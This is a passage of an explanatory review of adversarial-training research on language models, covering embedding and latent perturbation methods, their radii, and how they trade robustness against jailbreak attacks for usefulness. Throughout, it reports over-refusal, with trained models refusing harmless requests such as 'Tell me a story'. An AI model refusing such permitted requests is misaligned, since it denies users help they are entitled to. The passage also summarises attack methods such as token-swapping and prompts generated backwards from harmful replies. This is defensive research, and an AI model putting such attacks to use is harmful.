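| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

The main text gives a radius of 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, but the appendix lists 0.3 for both. If the appendix is right, the larger radius might explain Phi-3-Mini's refusals. The CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini, with a listed radius of 0.05, answered 90% of the harmless requests and resisted all the attacks in the table. But Gemma answered every harmless request with the same listed radius of 0.3, and the two Phi-3-Mini versions also differ in their loss, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the radius.

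A separate experiment varied the radius and β across seven Gemma models trained with CAPO. According to the main text, a larger radius made the models more robust but less useful. The appendix describes the opposite trade-off for the same results. As the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, the attacker's loss fell from 14.9 to nearly zero, which means less robustness, while the score on the MMLU exam rose from 0 to 39%. The main Gemma model trained with CAPO had a radius of 0.1 and scored 37.5% on the exam, close to the original's 38.9%, so that radius doesn't ruin a model by itself.

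The wording of the training data can also cause *over-refusal*, where a model refuses harmless requests. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and harmful requests showed the same pattern. It had apparently learned to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general explanation: harmful training requests contain harmless cues as well as harmful ones, and the model learns to refuse in response to both. A smaller perturbation ball wouldn't prevent this, because the cues are already in the unaltered text.

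### A correlation from four models

Developers of closed models mostly need protection against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore compared how well their Gemma models resisted embedding attacks and token-swapping attacks. The losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). They suggest that the embedding attack, which takes less compute, could substitute for the token-swapping attack.

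The correlation was computed from only four models, all from one family and trained with one method. The number of models can be inferred from the p-value. With four data points, the standard test for a correlation r gives p = 1 − |r|, so a p-value of 0.0075 means r = 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. The same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.09 with three points and about 0.001 with five.

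One extreme model can produce a high correlation between losses under the embedding and token attacks. Suppose four models have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 20 under the embedding attack and 2, 3, 1 and 20 under the token attack. The correlation is 0.99 across all four models but −0.5 across the first three. Both losses are also computed only on the target string.

Stronger evidence comes from training Gemma with the same preference loss but without perturbations, which reduced the success rate of the token-swapping attack by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40. Training with perturbations reduced it by 52.5 points. Even training with a single attack step, as long as the ball's radius, reduced it by 62.5 points.

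This training does not protect against attackers who exceed the perturbation limit. When Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the embeddings of their trained models without a limit, the loss went to zero on every model. As with circuit breakers, someone who has the weights can still produce the target string.

### Why would small balls help against whole tokens?

A text attack adds or replaces whole tokens, which changes the input far more than the perturbation limit used in training allows. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why the training still protects against text attacks. The analysis uses a linear transformer, a much simpler model without the step that turns attention scores into proportions.

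This model's task is to learn a rule from examples. It receives N pairs of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule and must apply the rule to a new input, the query. An embedding matrix first converts each example into a vector. During training, the attacker moves each example's vector by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last M raw examples by up to ρ, which stands for adding tokens to a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error is at most

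O((1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1)

where O(…) leaves out constant factors. The σ's are the *singular values* of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound, even though the test attack changes the raw inputs.

Suppose the two singular values are 1 and 2. Their fourth powers sum to 17, so the fraction is 17 with no perturbation, 8.5 with ε = 1 and 1 with ε = 2. With ε = 0.05 it is 16.9999, because 0.05 to the fourth power is tiny. The formula therefore predicts a noticeable benefit only when ε is comparable to the smallest singular value. Evening out the singular values can help more. If both were 1.5, the fraction would be 2 without any perturbation.

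The theory leaves out the risk of a large ball because it includes no refusals, harmless questions or requests whose meaning could change. The attacker moves only the examples, and the right answer to the query stays the same however far they move. The formula therefore has no term that counts against a larger radius. The proof also replaces the real training loss with a simpler one that is always at least as large. Reducing the upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the O(1) term doesn't shrink as the radius grows.

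Fu and Wang then used six chat models to test an idea from the theory, by penalising the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values. The usefulness score in the table is the share of replies that a judge model preferred to an older model's.

| Model | Usefulness: original | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Token-swapping success: ordinary | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
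| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

The penalty made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful, but Llama 3.1 lost a third of its remaining usefulness and gained only one percentage point of robustness. The runs with the penalty also gave the attack-related terms a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. A lower weight on safety could by itself make a model more useful and easier to attack, and Vicuna became both. Changing the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1 had little consistent effect, and the paper reports no run with the lower weight and no penalty.

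The radius was 0.05 in every run, so the experiments didn't test the prediction that a larger one helps. They show that a small radius doesn't guarantee a useful model, since Mistral's usefulness score fell from 91% to 16% under ordinary training.

### Concentrating on the hardest examples

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, a method that keeps the attack and its radius unchanged but gives more weight to training examples on which the attack still works well. Ordinary training averages the loss over all examples, whereas WARDEN gives an example with loss L a weight proportional to exp(L/τ). A smaller τ concentrates the training on the hardest examples.

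Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3. With τ = 10, the third gets 38% of the weight, close to an equal share. With τ = 1, it gets 79%. A second kind of ball limits how far the weights can move from equal shares, where distance is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The radius of this ball is unrelated to how far an embedding moves.

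On Mistral, this reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 10% to under 6% when added to the basic method, and from 44% to 21% when added to CAPO. Some versions became much less useful. On Zephyr, a relative of Mistral, adding it to CAPO reduced attack success from 23% to 12%, but the model then answered only 47.5% of the 40 harmless requests, down from 97.5%. One version of Llama 3 resisted every attack but answered 65% of the harmless requests, while another let 4.5% of attacks through and answered all the harmless requests.

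Over-refusal can therefore increase while the embedding radius stays the same. Giving hard examples more weight may also magnify labelling mistakes. If a perturbation has made a prompt unclear, the model may be slow to learn to refuse it, and the high loss would then increase that prompt's weight. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but found that attacks succeeded least often at a moderate KL radius of about 0.1 and more often at larger radii.

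### Perturbing the hidden layers

*Latent adversarial training* adds the perturbation δ to the model's internal activations instead of its input. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g is the part after it, the model computes g(f(x) + δ) instead of g(f(x)). In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) limited the L2 norm of δ and chose the limits by trying different values. They usually got better results by perturbing several layers, each with its own limit. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one such setup, with perturbations at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24, an L2 limit of 6 and 16 attack steps.

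Perturbing the hidden layers can be quicker than perturbing embeddings. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports training times of 45 to 90 minutes, compared with 5 to 11 hours for continuous adversarial training. But meaning is even harder to check in the hidden layers, because they have no vocabulary of tokens to compare a perturbed vector with.

The most direct evidence for a limit comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. Without using a target string, they search for 64 directions in an early layer that each change a later layer strongly and in a different way. They add one direction at a time, multiplied by a fixed strength, and train the model to refuse harmful requests despite it.

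On Qwen2.5, raising the perturbation strength from 5 to 15 made the replies under attack more harmful and more varied, and training on these attacks made the model more robust. Beyond 15, the replies kept getting more varied but scored lower for harmful content. The model trained on these stronger attacks was slightly less robust, refused more harmless prompts and gave worse answers. One would expect this if strong perturbations destroy the request, but the researchers didn't check whether the replies still addressed it. The best strength also differs between models. The researchers used 15 for Qwen2.5 but 1.5 for Llama 3 and Mistral.

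Defenders also guard against over-refusal by applying the same perturbations to harmless prompts during training and requiring the model to behave as the original did without them. The model then can't learn to treat a perturbation as a signal to refuse, because perturbations appear with both harmful and harmless prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues never perturb the harmless questions, so in their method an odd-looking vector always accompanies a refusal.

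The original Llama 3 refused 10% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 38% after latent training towards fixed targets, and 20% after training with the new method. The fixed-target version also remained vulnerable to an attack that disguises requests as code. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 100, replies to that attack scored 22 before training, 19 after fixed-target training and 8 after training with the new method.

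### Training without a limit

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, reject the assumption that the perturbation must preserve the prompt's meaning. In their view, a safe model should avoid writing harmful content whatever the input, so the trainer can treat prompts simply as triggers. They set the ball's radius to infinity, so only the number of attack steps limits the perturbation.

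Their argument justifies the target term, but their loss gives refusal at least as much weight as that term, so the model could still learn to refuse questions about cake.

The steps also limit the perturbation much less than in the original method. For Mistral, Xhonneux and colleagues took ten steps of 0.0001, so a coordinate could move by at most 0.001. Hu and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.1 on Llama 3, so a coordinate could move by up to 2 if these are also signed steps.

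The results don't show that removing the limit did extra harm. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, the original Llama 3 answered 66.0%. After continuous training with no limit it answered 46.4%, and a published version trained with limited perturbations in its hidden layers answered 44.4%. These last two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the limit's effect, and Hu and colleagues don't compare limits of different sizes within the same method.

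Continuous training and latent training both protected the model much less against prompts written in ordinary text than against the token-swapping attack. Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that would naturally precede a harmful reply. Like from-scratch optimisation, this method works backwards from the desired output. At least one such prompt succeeded for 98% of requests on the original model, 88% after continuous training and 94% after latent training. The same training reduced the token-swapping attack's success rate from 39% to 4% and 9% respectively.

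Perturbing known prompts, however strongly, evidently didn't prepare the models for these new wordings. When Hu and colleagues added generated prompts to the training data and perturbed those too, the success rate of the rewritten prompts fell to 32%, while the model still answered 46.4% of the XSTest questions.
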